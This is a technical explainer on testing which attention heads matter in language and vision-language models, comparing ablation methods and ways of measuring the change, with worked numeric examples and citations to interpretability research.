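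A head that matters for every wording may still be responding to different things in different wordings. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should end with "Mary". They then grouped similar circuits. In GPT-2 small the groups depended on the order of the names, but in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they depended on the surface wording.

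GPT-2 small used the same head in layer 9 (counting from zero) for both orders of names, but the head received different information in each case. When the right name came second in the opening pair, earlier heads had marked it as the second item. When it came first, the head relied on more general cues about the sentence's structure. Switching off this head for each order would show whether the model needs it, but not that the information it receives differs.

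It helps to keep the answer format fixed, repeat the test on a few paraphrases, and report the exact wording. A result that holds for only one phrasing may be real, but it applies only to that phrasing.

### Choosing heads from their attention

Looking at the attention maps from the run that produced the answer is the way to choose heads that takes the least compute, because it requires no further runs, however many heads the model has.

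VisQA's experts took this approach with the question "Is the person wearing shorts?" They saw that the head LV_0_1 linked "shorts" to the box labelled "shorts", and "person" to boxes such as "woman" and "leg". More generally, they suspected that the model located the objects in the question in its first language-to-vision layer. Jaunet and colleagues switched off all four heads in that layer, and the answer changed from a correct "yes" to "no", the more frequent answer. The result supports the experts' guess about the four heads as a group, but it doesn't show that LV_0_1 was responsible for the change.

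The k-number is quicker to use than the maps, but it can mislead in language models, where many heads put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. This pattern is called an attention sink. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that such heads are widespread in text-generating models with more than about 100 million parameters, though absent from the first two layers of those tested. These heads have very low k-numbers, so they would top a list of focused heads. A user should check where a head's attention goes before assuming that a low k-number means the head is important.

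A head that focuses its attention on something other than the first token can also be unimportant. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined a transformer that predicts numbers from tables of data. Two of the three heads in its first layer had equally concentrated attention, with an entropy (a measure of spread) of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a simple multiplication task, removing one of them had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times that of any other head in the model. Removing the other had almost no effect. The model handles tables rather than language, but it uses the same attention mechanism.

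### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before VisQA, researchers already disagreed about whether attention explains a model's decisions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that processes text word by word. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

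Neither held consistently. The average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts from two newsgroups, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for its prediction. But Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

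The correlations were much higher, about 0.65 for film reviews, in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer. This is probably because a recurrent network has already mixed information from neighbouring words, so the vector at "was" may contain much information about "waste". Transformers mix positions again in every layer, so an attention map can highlight one word when the head is using information about another. In HeadVis, for example, one head attended to the word "a" because an earlier head had stored information about Zambia there.

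According to Kadem and Zheng, a second critique from the same year, by Serrano and Smith, similarly found that removing words with high attention often had little effect, while removing words with low attention sometimes made the model fail badly.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, so they did not show that any trained model would produce them. The model also reduces each film review, which averages 179 words in their data, to a single number, so many combinations of weights will give the same result. The original weights could still be one explanation among several.

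To test whether the models needed attention at all, they also trained versions that weighted every word equally. F1 (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on predicting diabetes from hospital records. They concluded, "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped two news datasets from later tests.

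In another test, they gave the trained attention weights to a simple network that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the trained weights, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. The trained weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

VisQA also imposes equal weighting on a head, but it does so in a model that has already been trained, to measure whether that model uses its learned attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model under that restriction to measure whether a model could manage without learned attention. A trained model might fail the VisQA test even if a new model trained with equal weighting would do well.

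Much of the argument concerned which input words matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends answering that with saliency methods, because they are designed to assign importance to each part of the input. Which attention heads matter is a different question, and you can't answer it with a list of important words.

Both sides found out what attention does by changing it. Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights in a trained model and found that the exact weights hardly mattered for the review in question. An attention map can suggest a head to test, but it doesn't show what the head passes on or how later layers use it. Switching the head off tests the suggestion. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) interviewed five researchers for *AttentionViz*, one of whom said that visualisation helps to "formulate hypotheses to test". Yeh and colleagues also point out that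 VisQA shows one input at a time, so a pattern in a single map may not recur. Their own tool plots the queries and keys from many inputs together.

### Choosing heads from gradients

An attention map is the same whichever answer the user is interested in. A gradient score takes the answer into account. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's error would change if each number in a head's output changed slightly. Let $z_h$ be the output of head $h$ and $L$ the error on the right answer. Extending the slope in a straight line to the point where the output is zero gives

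$$L(z_h = 0) - L(z_h) \;\approx\; -\,z_h \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_h}.$$

Suppose a head's output is $(2, -1)$ and the slopes are $(-0.3, 0.1)$. Their dot product is $-0.7$, so removing the head should raise the error by about 0.7. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) uses the absolute value of this product, averaged over a dataset. A head that helps and a head that harms can then get the same score, so a user who wants to tell them apart needs the signed product.

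Scoring every head takes only one forward run and one backward run, which computes all the gradients. The score that VisQA's experts asked for would differ slightly, because Jaunet and colleagues suggest taking the gradient with respect to a statistic such as the k-number.

Another score takes even less compute because it needs no backward pass. It measures how far a head's output points in the direction that raises the right answer's logit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives this score as an approximation to the gradient that counts only the direct path from the head to the output. A head that works mainly by supplying information to later heads can therefore get a low score.

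The same derivation shows why head scores are hard to compare across questions. The gradient of the usual training error shrinks in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right answer. If $p$ is 0.999, every head's score will be tiny. The ranking of heads within that question may still be sound, but an average over several questions will mostly reflect those where $p$ was lower. Using the gradient of the logit margin (the right answer's raw score minus a wrong one's) avoids this shrinkage.

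Gradient scores are least reliable for a single question, which is the case here. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, compared circuits for single prompts with a circuit for a whole task in GPT-2 small, limiting each circuit to 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. The task circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance, and the single-prompt circuits recovered less than 50% on average. They attribute the weaker single-prompt results to noise in the gradients, which averaging over many prompts would reduce, and to scoring each connection separately although connections act in combination.

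On multiple-choice astronomy questions with a model of about a billion parameters, the ordinary gradient method did no better than choosing at random until it included roughly 100,000 connections, a quarter of the total. Wu and Barez then added paraphrases of each question to the search, and across a broader set of exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour. Scoring heads on several wordings is therefore worthwhile even when only one wording matters, provided that the chosen heads are then tested on that wording.

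Scores also go out of date, because switching off one head changes the gradients and the vectors that reach later heads. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), a paper on removing heads to shrink a model, warns that the old scores can mislead and need recomputing after each removal. The choice of score also affects which layers lose heads. In *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), a score based on gradients alone mostly removed heads from the lower layers, while adding a measure of how spread out the attention was led to removals throughout the model.

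### Switching off every head in turn

An exhaustive search replaces the estimates with measurements. The user runs the intact model once, then once more for each head, with that head pruned. Kadem and Zheng calculate the number of tests by multiplying the number of layers by the number of heads per layer, which works for models whose layers are all alike. VisQA's model requires 136 tests plus the intact run, which would take less than five minutes at two seconds a run.

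It is also practical to test small language models. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers with 16 query heads each, or 448 heads in all. The table gives the number of runs for one question, including the run with no heads pruned.

| How the user chooses heads | VisQA's model (136 heads) | Qwen3-1.7B (448 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps, k-numbers or direct contributions to the answer | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient score | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
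| Switching off each head | 137 | 449 |
| Switching off each pair of heads | 9,181 | 100,129 |

Each extra paraphrase multiplies these numbers. Testing connections instead of heads takes far more compute. Wu and Barez count two forward runs per connection for direct tests, or almost 65,000 runs for GPT-2 small.

Testing pairs of heads takes about five hours for VisQA's model at the same speed, but it can find heads that single-head tests miss. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing them one at a time may show no effect, so a search through single heads would miss both. A gradient score can miss them too.

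*HydraHead* gives evidence, for Qwen3-1.7B, against switching off whole layers first to narrow the search for important heads. On a test of finding information in a long text, the importance of heads was very uneven within layers, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.62 (0 would mean that all the heads in a layer mattered equally). The important heads were also scattered through the model, and ten layers contained both a critical head and several replaceable ones. Removing one of those layers would remove all its heads at once, changing the answer without showing which head was responsible.

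A reasonable compromise is to score every head with a gradient, add any that stand out in the attention maps, and switch off the most promising 20 or so one at a time. That takes about 22 runs per question. For a model as small as VisQA's, the exhaustive search is practical anyway. Either way, the chosen heads need testing on questions that weren't used to choose them, because some heads in any large search will change an answer by chance.

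## What to put in the head's place

The simplest way to prune a head is to add nothing to the residual stream in place of its output. But the later layers always received that output during training, so its absence can disturb them for reasons unrelated to the information the head carried. Researchers use at least five replacements, and the same head can look vital under one and useless under another.

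### Five replacements

Let $a^h_i(x) = r^h_i W^h_O$ be the vector that head $h$ adds at position $i$ when the model receives input $x$ (a question, with its image if there is one). Switching off the head means adding some other vector $\tilde a^h_i$ instead:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{uniform attention:}\quad & \tilde a^h_i = \Big(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} v^h_j\Big) W^h_O \\
\text{zero ablation:}\quad & \tilde a^h_i = 0 \\
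\text{mean ablation:}\quad & \tilde a^h_i = \mu^h_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[a^h_i(x')\big] \\
\text{resample ablation:}\quad & \tilde a^h_i = a^h_i(x') \ \text{ for one randomly drawn } x' \\
\text{optimal ablation:}\quad & \tilde a^h = a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of positions that position $i$ may attend to, and the first sum runs over those positions. $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are.

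VisQA uses uniform attention, which removes only the differences in how much the head attends to each position. If a head had picked out a knife from 36 objects, it would now pass on one thirty-sixth of the knife's value and the same share of every other object's, so some information about the knife would still get through.

To compare zero ablation with mean ablation, *Thinking Sparks!* splits the head's output into two parts, $a^h_i(x) = \mu^h_i + \delta^h_i(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average output over a reference set of inputs and $\delta$ is the deviation from that average on input $x$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta$. Resample ablation keeps $\mu$ but replaces $\delta$ with that of an unrelated input.

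Li and Janson (2024) introduced the last method on the list in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It uses a single constant, chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones over many inputs. They call an ablation "total" if the replacement does not depend on the current input. Uniform attention is only partial by that definition, because it averages the current question's values.

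### A focused head

A small example shows how far the methods can differ. Take the direction in the residual stream that raises the right answer's score relative to a wrong one, and measure how far each of a head's values pushes along it. Suppose the head attends to three positions with pushes of 4, −2 and 1, and gives them weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. It writes

$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.05 \times (-2) + 0.05 \times 1 = 3.55.$$

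Zero ablation removes the head's whole push of 3.55. Uniform attention makes the head write the plain average, (4 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1, which removes 2.55. If the head writes 3 on average over the reference set, mean ablation removes 0.55. The effect of resample ablation depends on which input is drawn. An input on which the head writes −1 lowers the push by 4.55, while one on which it writes 5 raises it by 1.45. The optimal constant can't be worked out from the head alone, because it depends on how the rest of the model responds.

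Whether 3.55 or 0.55 is the better measure depends on what the tester wants to know. This head pushes towards the same answer by about 3 whatever the question. A tester studying how the model handled this particular photograph may want to leave that constant in place. But if the tester suspects the model gives a common answer regardless of the picture, they are looking for such a constant, and mean ablation would not remove it.

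### A head at rest

A less obvious problem is that uniform attention can make an idle head write something. Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so an idle head still has to attend to some token. In an attention sink, it attends to the first token, often a special marker that opens every text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this marker as an outlet for surplus attention. If the head's value at that token is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing, but uniform attention brings in the values at other tokens too.

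Suppose the pushes at four positions are 0, 4, 3 and 1, and the head gives the first position a weight of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The head then writes 0.08. Replacing its weights with uniform attention is meant to switch the head off, but instead raises its output to (0 + 4 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2. If the answer changes, that increase may be the cause, and the model may never have needed the head.

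The table puts the two examples side by side, with illustrative figures for the resting head's average and for one random draw.

| Replacement | Focused head writes (normally 3.55) | Change | Resting head writes (normally 0.08) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 1 | −2.55 | 2 | +1.92 |
| Zero | 0 | −3.55 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Mean | 3 | −0.55 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Resample, one draw | −1 | −4.55 | 0.12 | +0.04 |

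In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) counted the heads that attend mostly to the first token in four sizes of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. They made up 44% of the heads in the smallest model and 31% in the largest. Most heads put either almost none of their attention on the first token or more than 80% of it. Schallon also cites an estimate by Gu and colleagues that over 70% of heads attend mostly to the first token. The pruning method from *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Schallon reports, could remove such heads from the more recent models Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 with negligible effect on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

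Schallon attributes the pattern in BLOOM to the model's position encoding, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, at a different rate for each head. It says the affected heads have the steepest penalties. But the paper's formula gives the last of 16 heads a rate of 0.0039, the lowest in the layer, compared with 0.71 for the first. A weak penalty seems a likelier explanation, because it makes it easier for a head to attend to the first token from far away.

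These counts measure attention, so a tester also has to look at the values to learn how many of the heads write almost nothing. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) scores heads by their values and outputs as well as their attention weights. It also describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues, who zeroed heads of Llama-2-7B one at a time. Zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia text did not change the model's loss there, but the effect could differ on GitHub text. A head that is dormant during one question may therefore be active during another, although Schallon found that the pattern in BLOOM was stable from prompt to prompt.

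Mean ablation is safe for a resting head even if the first token's value vector is large. In a model that generates text, the first position can attend only to itself, so its value vector depends only on the first token. If every prompt opens with the same marker, a head that attends only to that marker writes the same vector for every question, and mean ablation leaves its output unchanged. Zero ablation would remove that vector, which could affect the model's output if later layers rely on it.

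Some newer designs don't require a row to sum to 1. Schallon mentions one that uses a learned parameter instead, which removes the need for a resting place. In such a model, uniform attention with weights of $1/n_i$ could increase a head's total attention as well as spread it out. Comparing the length of the head's output vector before and after the intervention is a simple precaution in any model. If the vector is much longer afterward, the intervention has not removed the head in any ordinary sense.

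### Missing information and misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model's predictions. It can delete information the model needed, or it can insert information that is wrong or conflicts with the rest of the stream, an effect they call spoofing.

Suppose a head carries the information that a train is blue, and a tester replaces its output with the one it gave for a red train. This removes "blue" but also adds "red", so the model may answer as if the train were red. If other heads still carry "blue", the later layers receive a combination that may never have occurred in training. Only the effect of removing "blue" shows what the head was contributing, and this replacement mixes it with the effects of adding "red".

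Optimal ablation is designed to minimize spoofing. If two replacements both contain no information about the current input and one does more damage, the extra damage must come from the vector it inserts. The optimal constant does the least damage of all total ablations. To see why, let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the head's output is fixed at $a$, and let $a^*$ be the constant that minimizes it. The average loss under a random replacement is the average of $g(a)$ over the vectors drawn, which cannot be lower than $g(a^*)$. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can't do better either.

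Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences about Mary and John like those in the study by Franco and colleagues. They ablated single attention heads and feed-forward blocks and measured how much each ablation changed the model's predictions. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

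| Replacement | Damage for the median component, as a multiple of optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.907 |

If their argument is right, about eight-ninths of the damage from zeroing the median component came from the substituted zeros, and only one-ninth from losing the component's information. Mean and resample ablation agree with the yardstick about equally well, so there is little reason to prefer one over the other just for ranking components. Zero ablation gives a noticeably different ranking.

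Li and Janson point out that the yardstick has its own weaknesses. A counterfactual sentence shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement can still contain useful information about the original. The figures also come from one small model and one type of sentence, and the multiples could be quite different for a modern vision-language model.

Optimal ablation also does not work for a single free-form question. If the set of inputs contains only one question, the constant that best preserves the prediction at a given position is the head's own output, so the measured damage is zero. The method needs many questions and a search for the constant, which Li and Janson do by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

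### What the average keeps

Zero and mean ablation can give very different results. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, used both to shrink GPT-2 small to the parts it needs for a single task. One task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, such as the "O" in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". They worked backwards from the last layer and removed any component whose ablation changed the predictions by less than a set threshold.

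With zero ablation, García-Carrasco and colleagues could cut the model by at most about 20%, not counting its vocabulary tables, before accuracy dropped sharply. With mean ablation, one reduced model kept all its feed-forward layers but only 2 of its 144 attention heads, and still got every validation example right. They suggest that zeroing a component is more likely than mean ablation to give later components inputs unlike those they normally receive.

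When all but two heads are mean-ablated, the other 142 still contribute, because mean ablation replaces each head's output with a constant that the model adds every time. The averages came from acronym prompts, so these constants can contain anything those prompts have in common, possibly including the fact that a capital letter comes next. The result therefore shows that two heads carry enough of what differs between one acronym and another, but not that the model could complete acronyms without the other 142. The same applies to the optimal constant, which is also fitted to the task.

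A tester who uses mean ablation therefore has to choose the reference set carefully. For the question "Is there a mirror in this image?", an average over other yes/no questions keeps any signal that the answer should be yes or no. An average over questions of every kind would remove part of that signal too, so the two tests measure different things, though both are reasonable.

The average must also be meaningful at each position. In questions built from one template, the fifth token may always name the object, so the head's average output there represents a typical object, but in freely worded questions the fifth token could be anything. *Thinking Sparks!* ran into this problem with competition mathematics prompts, which varied in length, content and stage of reasoning. In its pilot test, mean ablation hardly distinguished the "reasoning" heads from the "base" heads, so the main experiments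 used zero ablation.

Zeroing the two groups of heads had different effects, though not always in the expected direction. The small distilled model scored 26.6 on the 2025 AIME, 16.6 without its reasoning heads, and 23.3 without its base heads. The gap between the last two scores is about two of the competition's 30 problems. On AMC, an easier competition, removing the base heads did more harm, lowering the score from 66.2 to 53.0, while removing the reasoning heads lowered it to 59.0.

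Removing another group of heads, which the researchers had found with trivia questions, reduced the small model's score to exactly zero on all four tests. One test, GPQA, is multiple-choice, so even guessing should have earned a few points. The model had probably stopped producing usable answers. These heads may be essential to everything the model does, or their missing output may have disrupted the later layers. Zero ablation alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Zeroing the corresponding heads in a larger version of the model did not cause this collapse. The paper sensibly treats a large drop only as evidence that a model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

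### When the label and the procedure differ

Researchers use the names of these methods inconsistently. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) say they "mean-ablate" heads, but their formula sets every permitted attention weight in a row to the same value, $1/(i+1)$ for position $i$ counted from zero. This is uniform attention, the method VisQA uses. It averages over positions in the current input, whereas mean ablation averages over different inputs.

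The difference affects how to read their result. They trained a ten-layer, attention-only transformer to continue number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers. The model often still continued the sequences correctly. When they ablated four, six or all eight heads in a single layer, accuracy averaged over the choice of layer stayed close to its usual level. They conclude that the recovery doesn't depend on any particular set of heads within one layer.

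Even with all eight heads set to uniform attention, the layer still passes every position an average of the values before it. The experiment therefore shows that the model can do without selective attention in a typical layer, but not that it can do without the layer's heads. Averaging over layers could also hide one layer that matters a great deal.

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite mismatch. It calls its method "Undifferentiated Attention", which sounds like uniform attention, but the method multiplies all four of a head's matrices by a very small number $\epsilon$. Shrinking the query and key matrices makes the attention nearly uniform. Shrinking the value and output matrices as well multiplies the result by $\epsilon^2$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the head's output is about a millionth of an average, so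 the method is effectively zero ablation.

A coding mistake can swap uniform attention and zero ablation. Setting a head's attention scores to zero before the softmax produces uniform attention, because equal scores give equal weights. Setting the weights to zero after the softmax produces zero ablation. The phrase "zeroed the attention" could describe either, so readers need to find out which one a study used.

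### Where in the layer to intervene

Uniform attention has to replace the weights after the softmax and before the head averages its values. For the other methods, the natural place is just before the output matrix $W_O$, where each head's result still occupies its own block of numbers. After $W_O$ those blocks no longer exist. If each head's result has $d$ entries, the number in channel $m$ of the layer's output is

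$$y_m = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{k=1}^{d} r^{h}_{k}\,\big(W^{h}_O\big)_{km},$$

so every channel contains a contribution from every head.

Consider a layer with two heads whose results are single numbers, 2 and 3, and let

$$W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (2,\ 3)\,W_O = (5,\ -1).$$

Zeroing the first head before $W_O$ gives $(0, 3)\,W_O = (3, -3)$, which is exactly what the other head contributes. If a tester instead zeroes the first half of the finished output, assuming that it belongs to the first head, the result is $(0, -1)$, which combines parts of both heads' contributions. This mistake is easy to miss because the program raises no error and returns a plausible number.

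Mean and resample ablation have the same effect whether they are applied to the head's result $r^h$ or to the vector it writes, $r^h W^h_O$. Multiplication by $W^h_O$ is linear, so averaging before or after it gives the same vector. If the software can only read the layer's output, the tester can still compute $r^h W^h_O$ separately and subtract it. Any bias that the layer adds after $W_O$ is not part of any head's output and should stay.

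### Letting later heads respond

The result of an ordinary ablation includes the effects of the missing output on later layers, such as changes in other heads' attention patterns. Experimenters can hold some of these later computations fixed.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of attention head that work together. Suppose a text contains "cup saucer" and later "cup" again. A previous-token head stores, at the position of "saucer", the information that "cup" came before it. When the model reaches the later "cup", an induction head in a higher layer uses that information to find "saucer" and raise its score as the next word. Olsson and colleagues found that knocking out induction heads in small models greatly reduced how much the models benefited from earlier text.

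If the tester removes the previous-token head and lets the induction head recompute its attention, the induction head no longer attends to "saucer", and the prediction gets worse. In pattern-preserving ablation, the tester first runs the intact model and saves all its attention maps, then makes the later heads use those maps in the ablated run. The induction head still attends to "saucer" and can copy it, so the prediction changes much less. This difference shows that the previous-token head affects the prediction mainly by directing another head's attention.

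Freezing the attention maps only partly isolates a head's direct effect. A later head $g$ computes $r^g_i = \sum_j A^g_{ij} v^g_j$. Removing an earlier head can change both the weights $A^g$ and the values $v^g$, and freezing the maps fixes only the weights. To measure the direct effect alone, a tester must also freeze the outputs of later heads and feed-forward layers.

Yang, Jian and colleagues use a method called path patching. They gave language and vision-language models a written description of someone turning round in a room, and asked what the person would see after the last turn. They then replaced one head's output with what that head produced when the direction of the last turn in the text was reversed, and froze the other components. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, nearly all the heads with a noticeable effect were in layers 21 to 28, and heads in early layers had almost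 no effect.

That is good evidence about the late heads, especially since zeroing those with the largest effects lowered accuracy far more than zeroing random ones. But it is poor evidence that the early heads are unimportant, because freezing the later heads blocks any effect an early head has by supplying information to them.

VisQA's language-to-vision heads have exactly zero direct effect on the answer, however much the model depends on them, because they write to the positions of objects while the model reads its answer from a special token among the words. A test of whether the answer needs such a head should therefore let everything after the head respond to the change.

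### Which replacement to use

For a single free-form question, zero ablation and uniform attention are practical because they need no other inputs. Zero ablation is also easy to reproduce, since it requires no choice of reference set. Uniform attention is useful for testing a guess that came from an attention map. If a head seems to matter because it links "shorts" to the right box, making it attend equally to every position directly tests whether that selective attention matters. Uniform attention is a poor choice for heads that put most of their attention on the first token by default.

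Mean ablation is better when the tester has a set of similarly worded questions and wants to know what the head contributes to distinguishing them. Resample ablation always substitutes a vector the head really produced, but a single draw can be misleading, so the test needs several. With a pair of matched questions, the tester can choose the draw deliberately, for example by putting a head's output from "Is the train red?" into the run for "Is the train blue?" If the answer changes, the head's output probably contained something about the colour. Optimal ablation adds the least damage of its own, so it is worth the extra computation for ranking many heads over a large set of questions.

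Once the averages have been computed, trying both zero and mean ablation takes only one more run per head. If the answer changes under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, either the answer depended on a constant part of the head's output, present for every question in the reference set, or removing that part disrupted the later layers. Adding back only the constant part in stages can help show how much of it the answer needs.

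## Measuring the change and comparing it with chance

VisQA shows the five highest-scoring answers before and after pruning, so the user first notices whether the top answer has changed. Such a change is a poor measure of how much a head matters, because it depends on how far ahead the top answer was before pruning.

Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no" and gives the right answer, "yes", a probability of 0.95. Switching off a head lowers that probability to 0.60. The model still answers "yes", so neither the number of flipped answers nor accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly) changes. But the log-probability of the right answer has fallen by ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), and the odds on "yes" have dropped from 19:1 to 1.5:1.

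### Four ways to measure one change

Let $s$ and $p$ be the intact model's raw scores and probabilities, and $\tilde s$ and $\tilde p$ those of the pruned model. For a right answer $r$ and a chosen wrong answer $w$, the three continuous measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fall in log-probability:}\quad & \ln p(r) - \ln \tilde p(r) \\
\text{fall in logit margin:}\quad & (s_r - s_w) - (\tilde s_r - \tilde s_w) \\
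\text{divergence:}\quad & \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{\tilde p(t)}
\end{aligned}$$

The last one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, sums over every possible answer or next token $t$. The margin is also easy to calculate from probabilities alone, because $s_r - s_w = \ln\big(p(r)/p(w)\big)$, the log-odds between the two answers.

The table compares the measures for three changes in a model with two possible answers.

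| Probability of the right answer | Does the answer flip? | Fall in log-probability | Fall in logit margin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.60 | No | 0.46 | 2.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.52 to 0.48 | Yes | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 0.9999 to 0.99 | No | 0.01 | 4.62 | 0.009 |

The smallest change in the margin produces the only flip in the table. In the last row, the log-probability hardly moves, although the odds fall from 9,999:1 to 99:1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2, uses log-odds instead because a rise in probability from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 nats to the log-probability.

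*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends calculating several measures, since each takes little time once the model has run, and trusting the logit margin most when they give different results. It favours the margin because heads add vectors to the residual stream, and an added vector changes a logit by a roughly fixed amount. A head that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The margin is also unaffected by any head that raises both answers' logits equally, such as one that makes the model more likely to say "yes" or "no" rather than a colour.

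The margin can be misleading when the intact model is wrong. Suppose the margin is −3 because the model strongly prefers the wrong answer. Any damage that flattens the scores will bring the margin closer to zero, making it look as if the user has removed a harmful head. To guard against this, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the right and wrong answers' scores separately.

A different weakness of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show this in GPT-2 small with the sentences about Mary and John. They gave the model an altered sentence, restored one head's output from the original, and measured the change in the score of the name that was correct in the original. One head in the last layer is known to lower the correct name's score. The altered sentence had already reduced that name's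 probability to 0.03 on average, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Restoring this head lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass their threshold, but they easily detected the head with the logit margin.

KL divergence is useful when there is no obvious wrong answer to compare with. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or damage, and it also includes changes in the probabilities of tokens the tester doesn't care about.

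The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind the Mary-and-John task using 15,840 combinations of published settings, and summarized each of the 7,561 circuits found in a short statement of its size and the layers it mostly lay in. Two combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Keeping the measure fixed reduced this to 59.4%, a larger drop than fixing any other setting produced. This is one task in one small model, and the circuits consist of connections rather than whole heads, but it is a good reason to choose the measure before seeing the results.

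### When the model writes sentences

A model that writes its answer gives scores to one token at a time, so the tester has to decide what to measure. The easiest solution is to use multiple-choice questions. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, gave vision-language models questions with four lettered options and read the probabilities of the four letters as the next token, rescaled to add up to 1. This takes one run, and nobody has to judge any text. However, rescaling can hide damage. If the total probability of the four letters falls from 0.98 to 0.02 because the model is about to write something else, the rescaled probabilities may not change. Recording the total before rescaling would reveal the drop.

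For longer answers, the tester can supply the right answer's tokens one by one and add up their log-probabilities:

$$\ln p(a \mid q) = \sum_{n} \ln p(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}).$$

Suppose "hair dryer" is two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and pruning lowers the first to 0.2. The total log-probability falls from −0.80 to −1.71, a drop of 0.92 nats. The second token keeps its probability of 0.9 only because the tester has supplied "hair". When generating freely, the model might have written "cell phone". The method also scores only one wording, so a model that switches to "hairdryer" will appear to have become worse. Each extra token lowers the total, so totals can be compared for the same answer before and after pruning, but not for answers of different lengths.

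Generated text also varies by chance, because many programs pick each token at random according to its probability. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, one of two runs will be right and the other wrong in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, even with every head on. A tester can avoid this by always taking the highest-scoring token, or can generate many answers with and without the head and compare the proportions that are correct. Taking the top token makes a run repeatable, but if two tokens are nearly tied early in a long answer, a small effect from pruning can change which one is chosen and so alter the rest of the text. A very different text is therefore weak evidence of a large effect.

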